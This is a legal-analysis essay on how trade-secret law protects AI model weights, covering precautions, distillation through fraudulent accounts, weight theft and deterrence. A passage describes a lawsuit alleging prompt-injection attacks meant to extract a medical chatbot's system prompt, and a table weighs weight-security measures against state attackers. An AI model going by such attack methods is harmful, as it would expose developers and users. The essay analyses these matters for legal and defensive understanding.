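An owner can also hurt its claim by treating all its information alike. DEV complained that Rockwell had put the same confidentiality stamp on drawings that weren't secret. Posner replied that an owner could already lose its rights by stamping too little, and would be on a "razor's edge" if it could also lose them by stamping too much. But the Law360 article describes a 2018 case, *Opus Fund Services v. Theorem Fund Services*, in which an Illinois judge dismissed a claim because the owner had guarded its alleged secrets no better than its other corporate information. In *Call One v. Anzine*, from the same year and the same federal district, the owner had a policy of labeling everything confidential. It lost partly because nobody had labeled the information at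 issue, an argument that wouldn't have applied without the policy.

### What the requirement does to spending

In the earlier worked example, the owner of a $100 million secret spent $16.1 million on precautions without the law and $6.9 million with it. Now suppose that courts protect the secret only if the owner has spent some minimum amount on precautions, and that thieves know whether it has. An owner that spends less is then as exposed as if there were no law.

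| Minimum the court demands | What the owner spends | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| $5m | $6.9m | 10% |
| $12m | $12m | 6% |
| $20m | $20m | 3% |
| $30m | $16.1m | 10% |

A minimum of $5 million changes nothing, because the owner would have spent more anyway. A minimum of $12 million cancels over half of the $9.2 million that the law had saved. At $20 million, the owner spends more than it would have with no trade-secret law, because legal protection is worth the extra cost. It spends $13.1 million more than it would have chosen under the law without a minimum, and prevents only about $7.3 million in expected losses. The owner will meet any minimum below about $24.3 million. Above that, it forgoes legal protection and takes the precautions it would have taken with no trade-secret law.

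The measures CGW had neglected suggest that the real minimum is usually low, near the top row of the table. Most companies with a valuable secret would probably have confidentiality agreements and passwords even if no court required them, so for these companies the requirement offsets little of what the law saves them.

But the owner has to guess where the minimum is. Meade's *Indecision* (2013) argues that courts apply the requirement so inconsistently, even within one jurisdiction, that no owner can be sure of having done enough. An owner who thinks the minimum might be $5 million or $12 million may well spend $12 million to be safe. Slaby and colleagues add that courts judge an owner's efforts with hindsight. Bambauer's *Secrecy is Dead* (2016) observes that owners normally turn to trade-secret law only when their other protections have failed or are about to. The judge therefore tends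 to see precautions that didn't work, and by then the one that might have worked can look obvious.

### An arms race in precautions

AI may raise the minimum precautions that owners must take. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in the Chambers guide *Trade Secrets 2026*, point out that more information is becoming readily ascertainable, and the law doesn't protect information that others can easily obtain by proper means. They imagine an "arms race" in which owners must keep improving their precautions to stay protected. This might deter some takers, but they say it could also cause "over-investment in protective measures" and leave less money for producing valuable information, though they give no figures. For the near future, they expect courts applying Massachusetts law to keep looking mainly at whether the owner set real contractual and technical limits on access and use.

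The substitution argument would not cover part of this race. If a competitor can use AI to work out a secret lawfully from a product or public data, the owner has no one to sue. Trade-secret law never saved owners the cost of preventing such lawful discovery, and may increase that cost, as Friedman and colleagues accepted.

AI that helps thieves, by contrast, shouldn't raise the minimum much if owners need only take enough precautions to force a rival to use improper means. Gershenson and Pope seem to expect the minimum to rise anyway. They note that precautions that would have stopped a stagecoach robber are unlikely to count as reasonable against digital piracy. If courts agree, owners will have to pay for stronger precautions as thieves' tools improve, and the law will replace fewer of their precautions.

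How far such a race would go depends on what courts compare an owner's precautions with. Meade proposes judging owners by what a reasonable company in their industry would do, and the Law360 article advises companies to compare their precautions with those of their peers. Comparing companies with their peers would make the requirement more predictable, but it could also speed up the race. If a few cautious companies installed an expensive system, others might have to follow, even if the system wasn't worth its price. Posner's test would give those other companies a defense, because a court would have to count what the system would cost them, including the time their engineers would spend working around it.

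## How would the court's test apply to the copying of model weights?

Goldberg's ruling on aerial photography adds almost nothing when an employee or a hacker copies a developer's weight files, because that is already theft. It matters more when an outsider uses an attack that nobody foresaw, and most when a customer trains a rival model on answers bought from the developer.

### An employee or intruder copies the files

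An engineer who takes a developer's weights to a competitor breaches a duty of secrecy, and a hacker who breaks into the developer's servers to copy them commits theft. The UTSA and the DTSA list both as improper means. Neither could use the DTSA's exception for "lawful means", however broadly a court read it. A judge could rule against both without relying on DuPont v. Christopher.

The two sides would argue instead about the developer's precautions. The defendant's lawyers would ask how many people could open the files, what they had signed, and whether anyone would have noticed someone taking a copy. A developer with hundreds of researchers working on its models wouldn't necessarily lose, since Rockwell let 200 engineers use its drawings and could still pursue its case, but a developer as careless as CGW probably would lose.

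Courts can forgive fairly large gaps in a company's precautions. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2024), a man got access to an insurance-software company's product by pretending in an email to be working with one of its licensees. Compulife didn't verify his story. The court said the company perhaps should have required a second proof of identity, but still treated its precautions as reasonable, partly because Compulife encrypted its database and controlled its software through licenses.

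A developer may find it harder to hold the company that hired the thief liable. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed it again and did not let xAI amend it again. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

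### An attack that nobody foresaw

An outsider might learn the weights by some new method that involves no break-in, false login or disloyal employee. This case is the most like the flight over Beaumont, and the developer would need to rely on Goldberg's opinion. That opinion, which WIPO reprints, excuses owners from guarding against "unanticipated", "undetectable" or "unpreventable" spying. Under that wording, a developer could keep its trade secret even if it had done nothing to prevent this particular attack.

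The Eleventh Circuit treats *Christopher* as its own precedent and reads it the same way. In *Compulife*, the court wrote that a certain kind of reconnaissance may be improper even if the owner "took no measures" against it. If the new attack does involve breaking into a computer, the developer needs Goldberg's wording only to show that its precautions were reasonable.

A defendant might reply that hardly any attack on an AI developer is unanticipated now. In June 2026, a body from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away. It told company boards to reassess "long-standing trade-offs" in security, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned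 in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If a developer had signed that letter, a defendant could cite it as evidence that the developer anticipated an attack.

After such warnings, a developer can't easily claim that hacking in general took it by surprise. But it still doesn't know which attack to expect, just as a homeowner who has read that burglars are getting better doesn't know which window they will try. If courts treated every general warning as notice of every specific attack, no attack would count as "unanticipated", and developers would have a reason not to study their own weaknesses, or at least not to write down what they found.

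Foreseeability isn't decisive, because Goldberg joined his three adjectives with "or". DuPont could have foreseen the airplane but, Goldberg assumed, couldn't have blocked the view at a reasonable price. A published threat assessment should therefore raise what a court expects of a developer only when the developer can also afford a defense. A developer that ignored a flaw described in the assessment will probably lose if a cheap repair existed. If the only defense was to cut the model off from the people who use it, the developer has a good argument for not doing so.

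### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the discovery would help anyone reach a developer's weights.

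If it would, a developer that relied on the affected cryptography has been exposed for years without knowing it. Until this month, its lawyers could have credibly called an attack of this kind unanticipated, since careful companies everywhere relied on the same mathematics. The developer shouldn't be faulted because the flaw was always there. Courts ask what precautions were reasonable for an owner to take, and an owner can't respond to a flaw that nobody has reported.

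The argument is much weaker now. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes that notice. It also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is affected. Both are very common. Apple, Google, Microsoft and others urged organizations to switch "as soon as possible".

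A developer that knows about the problem must still decide how quickly to fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch to new cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. If courts compare owners with their peers, as Meade proposes, that date could become the benchmark. A developer that still used the old cryptography in 2028 would have trouble defending the delay, while one that lost its weights in January 2027, partway through the switch, probably wouldn't. A defendant's lawyers would also want to know exactly when Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the weaknesses, which was before their competitors did, but neither company has given the date.

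According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, officials said there was no immediate threat, but researchers expected attacks to improve. Both sides could quote this, with the owner emphasizing the lack of an immediate threat and the defendant emphasizing that attacks were expected to improve.

The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A thief might copy an encrypted weight file in 2026 and decrypt it in 2029. Goldberg described taking a secret "at a time when" its owner is taking reasonable precautions, which suggests that a court should judge the developer's precautions by the standards of 2026. That would help the developer, though by 2029 the model might not be worth much to either side.

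### Training a rival model on the answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about companies that distill someone else's. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler, explains that the distiller can send the model many carefully chosen questions through the ordinary customer interface, record the answers, and train its own model on them, without stealing weights or breaking into a server.

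Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September 2026, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Tian Feng, a former research director at the AI company SenseTime, calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back (quoted in Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in China's *Global Times*). American companies also distill competitors' models. Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's.

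A distiller ends up with weights that differ from the developer's but give similar answers to some questions. A developer that sues must therefore identify the secret that the distiller took. The answers can't be that secret, because the developer sent them to a customer. Tishler describes a theory in which the secret is everything the model has learned, which the developer lets customers use but never hands over. She reported in 2026 that no published decision was directly on point; the nearest precedent is about life insurance.

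### Insurance quotes by the million

Compulife sells software that compares life-insurance prices. It keeps the rates in an encrypted database and gets some of the rates from insurers before they are public. Anyone could get individual quotes for free on its website. Some competitors used automated queries to collect quotes from the site. According to Tishler, they took more than 43 million in four days, or over 120 a second. They displayed the quotes on their own websites, and Compulife's sales fell.

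In its first *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* decision (2020), the Eleventh Circuit set aside a judgment on the trade-secret claim and sent the case back for new findings. Each insurance quote was public, but the collection could still be a trade secret. The court wrote that copying quotes by hand would probably never be improper, but that using a bot to collect more than anyone feasibly could by hand might be, "in the same way that using aerial photography may be improper". Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets* (2020) reproduces the passage.

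After a second trial, Compulife won $184,225.87 in damages and twice that in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the trade-secret judgment in August 2024, again citing *Christopher*, but it emphasized the defendants' deceit instead of the number of quotes, which it had emphasized in 2020. It said that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, can be "perfectly legitimate" and that much of the internet depends on it. But these defendants had acted deceptively, because they copied the order of Compulife's own code so that their queries would work.

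*Compulife* helps developers but doesn't settle the matter. The scrapers obtained pieces of the database itself, and with enough of them could compete with its owner, whereas a distiller obtains no piece of the weights, however many questions it asks. The court analyzed the claim under Florida's version of the UTSA because the parties seemed to agree that federal law was much the same. It didn't discuss the DTSA's exclusion of lawful means, which a distiller sued under federal law would probably raise first.

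### The medical chatbot

A lawsuit filed in February 2025 might have answered some of these questions. OpenEvidence, which offers an AI model that answers medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence let members of the public ask two questions a week and licensed professionals ask as many as they liked. It accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs written to make a model reveal or do something it shouldn't. Pathway's alleged aim was to obtain the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model's answers, and to build a competing product. OpenEvidence called those instructions its "crown jewel".

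Hrdy (2025) expected OpenEvidence's claim in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* to look very strong at first, because Pathway had allegedly used someone else's medical identification number to pose as a licensed practitioner, misled the model and broken the terms of use. But Hrdy doubted that those terms created a duty of confidentiality, because they were standard terms that users couldn't negotiate. OpenEvidence would therefore have to prove improper means. It would also have to show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep its information secret, even though it had released the model to the public.

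Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. It argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any nonpublic information, and that prompting a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering (JD Supra, *Defending the Algorithm*). The judge never ruled on these arguments. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October, planning to press the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence then settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, leaving only the Doximity suit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

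Even a ruling for OpenEvidence would have settled little about weights. Because a system prompt is text, a model's output can contain the secret itself, whereas distillation gives a rival only examples of what the weights can do.

### Is distillation reverse engineering or an overflight?

Goldberg allowed a competitor to learn a process by reverse engineering "applied to the finished product". For an AI developer, the finished product is the model that customers pay to use. DuPont's process was visible from the air for a while because a chemical plant takes time to build, and DuPont earned nothing from the view, whereas an AI developer sells its model's answers every day. On this reading, a competitor who distills the model from those answers resembles a sauce maker who buys a rival's bottle and has a laboratory analyze it.

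Unlike the sauce maker, who buys the bottle under its own name, a distiller that opens thousands of accounts with false details has used misrepresentation, which both the UTSA and the DTSA list as improper. In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy (2025) thinks courts may treat distillation as misappropriation, especially where the terms of use forbid it. She notes that courts have already treated scraping this way. Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026) quotes Ng, a litigator, as saying that "technical feasibility alone does not make distillation lawful". A defendant may also face some prejudice, since a study that Hrdy co-wrote and describes on Written Description suggests that judges and jurors more readily find misappropriation when the defendant used AI.

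The terms of use are a weaker basis for liability than the false accounts. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions. Hrdy reports that some courts in trade-secret cases treat a knowing breach of such terms as improper in itself. But if that were the general rule, the sauce company could make it improper to reverse engineer its sauce by printing a ban on the label. A customer that distils a model under its own name, at its own expense and within the limits on its account has probably broken a contract, but its conduct isn't as devious as the Christophers' was.

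Goldberg's rule also depends on whether the developer could reasonably have defended against the copying. A developer can no longer say that distillation is unanticipated. In 2023 Hrdy asked a panel of trade-secret specialists whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several laughed, but in early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" using its outputs. The developer would instead have to argue that it can't prevent distillation at a reasonable cost.

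Anthropic's figures make that plausible. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. If Anthropic had allowed each account only two questions a week, as OpenEvidence did for the public, the same accounts would have needed more than six years, but few customers would pay for a service that limited. The only sure defense is to stop selling access, which would cost a developer far more than a roof would have cost DuPont. Checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious patterns of questions are cheaper but only partial defenses, and a court would probably expect some of them.

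A developer that sues over fraudulent accounts has a good chance of proving improper means. Proving that the distiller acquired a trade secret is harder, and *Christopher* doesn't help with that, because Goldberg assumed that the photographs revealed DuPont's process.

### What reasonable measures for weights would probably include

No court has yet said what a developer must do to protect its weights. Earlier cases about drawings, price lists and databases suggest precautions that any large developer could afford. Most of these would slow down a foreign intelligence service but not stop it.

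| Measure | Why a court would probably expect it | Where it falls short against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements, training and exit interviews | CGW lost largely because it had none of these | A spy will sign anything |
| Access only for staff who need it, with records of copying | Rockwell's sign-out system helped it keep its case alive | A state may need to recruit only one person with access |
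| Encryption and strong login checks | Compulife's encryption counted in its favor | A state may know of a flaw that the developer doesn't |
| A timely move to post-quantum cryptography | The NSA and leading developers have called for it | It can't protect encrypted files that a state has already copied |
| Terms of use, identity checks and monitoring of customers | Courts give weight to contractual and technical limits | A state can supply convincing false identities |

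A developer could improve every item on this list. It could keep its best model on computers with no outside connection, search staff at the door and bar anyone from working alone on the weights. But a court is unlikely to require these measures, because Goldberg called "an impenetrable fortress" an unreasonable requirement, and Posner would have considered how much such rules slow research.

The Five Eyes statement sets a higher standard, warning executives that "it is not enough to have controls" and that the controls must work during a real incident. In *Compulife*, the Eleventh Circuit wrote that if an owner's precautions were reasonable, "it doesn't matter that the defendant found a way to circumvent them". This rule is sensible for deciding who may sue, but under it a developer can fully meet the legal standard and still lose its weights to a state.

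## Can lawsuits and prosecutions deter those who would steal weights?

A developer that has taken reasonable measures can sue whoever steals its weights. But the law lets it spend less on guarding them only if the threat of punishment deters thieves. For that to happen, someone must identify the thief, a court must be able to reach the thief, and the thief must expect to lose more than the weights are worth to it. DuPont identified the photographers the same afternoon they photographed its plant, but the opinion does not show that it ever learned who hired them.

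These conditions multiply together, so a thief whom courts can hardly ever reach has little to fear from even a severe penalty. The table shows this with invented figures, in which the loss includes prison and a ruined career, converted into money.

| Thief | Gain from the theft | Chance of identifying the thief | Chance that a court can then reach it | Loss if a court does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
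| An engineer who sells the weights | $5m | 60% | 80% | $15m | $7.2m |
| An American rival | $500m | 50% | 100% | $2bn | $1bn |
| A foreign company with few US assets | $500m | 50% | 20% | $300m | $30m |
| A criminal gang | $20m | 20% | 10% | $40m | $0.8m |

On these figures, the law deters the engineer and the American rival but not the foreign company or the gang. Congress couldn't change this with harsher penalties. At the same odds, the gang would have to face a loss of $1 billion for the theft to be unprofitable, and it has less than that to lose.

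There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of closed weights from a leading American developer. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice the theft or may prefer not to announce it. The evidence on deterrence therefore comes from thefts of other secrets.

In 2024 the research organization RAND sorted attackers who might steal weights into five grades by their resources, from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each. The budgets are probably out of date, since AI now does some of the work that used to require skilled people.

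Criminal gangs and insiders have very different reasons to fear a court, although RAND put them in the same grade. An insider usually has a salary, a home and a reputation in the country where the developer can sue. The shared grade is sensible for a security team, which may find the two about equally hard to stop.

### Employees

The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

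The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. They would have helped a competitor build a data center, but they didn't contain model weights.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence on that point (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

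Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Either fine would be small for a well-paid engineer. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

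Other insiders have gone to prison for longer. Chenguang Gong stole technology for detecting missile launches and received 46 months, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Hao Zhang, whom a court did convict of economic espionage, received only 18 months and had to pay $476,835, according to the department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*. Someone who steals weights might get a longer sentence than Ding, because federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses and weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

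For most engineers at a leading developer, the prospect of losing a highly paid career is probably a stronger deterrent than the prison sentence, since a conviction would make it very hard to find similar work. How likely they think they are to get caught also matters more than the sentence, and Ding's case is mixed evidence on that risk. Prosecutors charged him almost two years after his first upload, and he had made himself unusually easy to find. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defense official, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" in China with the technology. An engineer who sold the files quietly to one buyer would have left fewer clues.

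Developers can improve those odds. Sarah Tishler, the litigator who wrote about distillation, says in Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) that companies once searched access logs after a theft, whereas monitoring systems can now raise an alarm or cut off access before the thief finishes. Companies have to buy those systems, so the threat of prosecution deters employees better when the developer spends more on monitoring them.

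OpenAI recently caught a suspect much faster. On September 30, 2026, it found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind the television in a conference room. It put a camera in the room, which filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint. FBI agents arrested him on October 9. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)).

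Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting conversations, so they do not have to prove that he took a trade secret. He has pleaded not guilty and faces at most five years in prison and a $250,000 fine (Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). In October, prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family as a reason to hold him (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). A judge agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). As in Beaumont, investigators quickly identified a suspect but have not said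 publicly whether anyone hired him.

### American rivals

A large American company that stole a competitor's weights would be taking a serious risk. A court can reach its offices, bank accounts and customers, and a judge could order it to stop selling the model. The company would also have trouble keeping the theft secret, because running a copied model as a product takes many engineers, any of whom might report the theft or leave for another company.

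It is hard for a developer to prove that a rival took part in a theft. AI companies have brought several trade-secret suits since 2025, mostly after employees changed jobs, and none of the best-known ones is chiefly about stolen weights. xAI's suit against OpenAI, which came to focus on one former senior engineer, failed because xAI couldn't show that OpenAI induced him to reveal anything about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Sarah Tishler says a company must show that its rival actually received and used the secret (Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*). xAI could still pursue the engineer himself, whom it had already sued separately.

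Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026, alleging that one of the employees had kept a company laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files about hardware (The Irish Times (2026), *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft*). The next month Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). In October OpenAI alleged that one of its own former employees had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

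These suits suggest that companies take the law seriously, but they also show how a company can use it for other purposes. According to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, fierce competition for engineers is one reason AI companies are turning to trade-secret litigation. The suits may therefore also deter honest engineers from changing jobs.

### Criminals

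A gang that stole weights could sell them or demand a ransom for not publishing them. It would be committing several federal crimes, including computer fraud, extortion and trade-secret theft. But many gangs work from countries that won't extradite them to the United States, and they keep their money where American courts can't seize it.

A case from February 2026 shows that the law can reach the seller of stolen secrets more easily than a foreign buyer. Peter Williams, an Australian who had been a general manager at an American defense contractor, sold software for breaking into computers to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The contractor had meant the software only for the US government and certain allies. A court in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. On the same day, the government imposed sanctions on the broker, its owner and a related company in the United Arab Emirates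 (Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*).

These were the first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires the president to choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve. Additional Treasury sanctions froze the network's property in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it. That will hurt the broker if it has American customers or keeps money in American banks, but may not matter much if it has neither. Williams, however, was sentenced to years in prison. For a gang that needs an inside accomplice, the insider's fear of a similar sentence could be the main obstacle the law creates.

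### Foreign companies

On paper, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. Copying weights from a server in Oregon would almost certainly be such an act.

A court has applied the same rule to civil suits. In 2008 several Motorola engineers in Malaysia left for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, and took thousands of confidential documents. Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017 and won. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Motorola could recover Hytera's profits from worldwide sales because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. It upheld $135.8 million in compensation under the DTSA and twice that in punitive damages.

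A foreign AI company could come under the same rule by advertising a model built on stolen weights to American customers, wherever the theft took place.

Collecting the money was harder. The trial judge had ordered Hytera to pay royalties on its continuing sales, and Hytera missed the deadline in July 2022. It paid $56 million into an escrow account only in September 2023, after the judge held it in contempt. In 2024, when Hytera pursued a related case in a Chinese court, the judge fined it $1 million a day and briefly banned it from selling radios anywhere. Judges had this leverage because Hytera wanted to keep doing business in the United States. A company with no American sales could have ignored the orders, and Motorola would have had to turn to Chinese courts, which rarely enforce American judgments.

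A developer can also ask the International Trade Commission to keep products made with a stolen secret out of the country. Foley & Lardner recommend this route because it acts on the goods, so it doesn't matter whether a court has power over the foreign company. They say a case usually takes 16 to 18 months. But the route has a large gap for AI, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has power only over physical goods, not digital files sent from abroad. An import ban could stop a robot with stolen weights inside it, but probably not a chatbot that Americans use over the internet.

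The government used the new sanctions law again on October 19, 2026, this time against Ding's Chinese start-up, Zhisuan, and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese start-ups. Americans can no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions probably do Zhisuan little harm, since few Americans would have invested in it after the trial. They could hurt MiraclePlus more, and other investors may now ask founders where their technology came from.

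### Foreign states

A developer can rarely sue a foreign government that steals its weights, because foreign states are immune from most lawsuits in American courts. Prosecutors can charge individual spies, but they need to catch the spies to put them on trial. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The officers stayed in China, and none has stood trial.

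Intelligence officers who travel abroad run some risk of arrest. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese officer, in 2018 when he came to meet an engineer from GE Aviation. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, but he went home two years later in a prisoner exchange. Such exchanges reduce the penalty that the next officer can expect.

Governments also steal through private companies. The US Treasury Department has sanctioned Shanghai Heiying, a security company that it says has employed numerous hackers backed by China. The sanctions block the company's property in the United States, so they are a serious penalty only if it has property there.

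Even when investigators know who took a secret, they may not be able to prove that a state wanted it. Ding had applied for a government talent program in Shanghai and written that he planned to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Chhabria found that this and other evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, in The Next Web, notes that a commercial recipient in China "is not the government of China". This makes the heavier charge, espionage, hard to use when a state works through a company.

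A state might still hold back for fear of trade restrictions, expulsions of diplomats or a cyberattack in return. But the American government decides whether to respond in these ways, and a developer can't count on it to do so as it could count on a court to punish a burglar.

### Once there are copies

DuPont wanted to stop the Christophers from circulating sixteen photographs. If DuPont had reached their client quickly, it might have recovered every print. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. They fit on a portable drive, and a thief can make a second copy in hours.

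If a rival company holds the only stolen copy, an injunction can still work well. The judge can order the rival to delete the weights and any model it trained from them, and can send someone to check. But an injunction binds only the parties to the case and those working with them. If the thief puts the weights on a file-sharing network, thousands of strangers can download them, and a judge can't name them all in an order.

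Publication also weakens the legal claim, because generally known information is no longer a trade secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against a man who had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs on his website, because the program had already spread so widely that the secret was probably gone. The first thief still owes damages, but people who obtain the secret after it becomes public may owe nothing.

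The weights of Meta's LLaMA, which was not a closed commercial model, leaked in early 2023. Meta had shared them with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but people went on copying and modifying the model.

Damages don't solve the problem either. An engineer with $2 million in savings who publishes weights worth $1 billion can repay 0.2% of the loss. Lawsuits are also slow. Motorola waited seven years for its appeals ruling, while a model may be out of date within a year or two.

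### Liability for the buyer

The law can discourage theft without punishing the thief, by making the weights hard to sell. A company that uses weights someone else stole can be liable, like the supermarket chain that bought the sauce company's schedule. A large model also needs many expensive chips to run. The companies that own or rent out the most chips generally have a lot to lose in an American court, so they have good reason to refuse stolen weights.

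This could change the gang's decision in the earlier example. Suppose the attack costs $3 million. If a buyer would pay $20 million for the weights, the gang makes a large profit even after its expected loss of $0.8 million. If the risk of a lawsuit scares off respectable buyers and the best remaining offer is $3 million, the gang loses money, even though it is no more likely to be caught.

The law lowers the price of stolen weights more if buyers can tell they are stolen and the developer can prove it. The developer can easily match an exact copy against the original, but it first has to see the buyer's file, and a thief can train the model a little further so that the weights no longer match. A buyer in a country that ignores American judgments may not care where the weights came from. A lower price also wouldn't deter an intelligence service that steals weights for its own government,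 because it doesn't need a buyer.

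## Would lower spending on securing weights be a saving for society?

When a developer decides how much to spend on protecting its weights, it considers its own losses from a theft. That was adequate in DuPont's case. If a rival had learned to make methanol by DuPont's process, DuPont would have lost some profits and the rival would have gained some, but the neighbors would have been no worse off. A stolen AI model could hurt people unconnected to its developer, so a developer that spends less on security may be saving money partly by exposing them to more risk.

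Whether lower spending would be a saving also depends on what the money buys, and securing a data center is less like putting a roof over a chemical plant than it might seem.

### The roof and the secure data center

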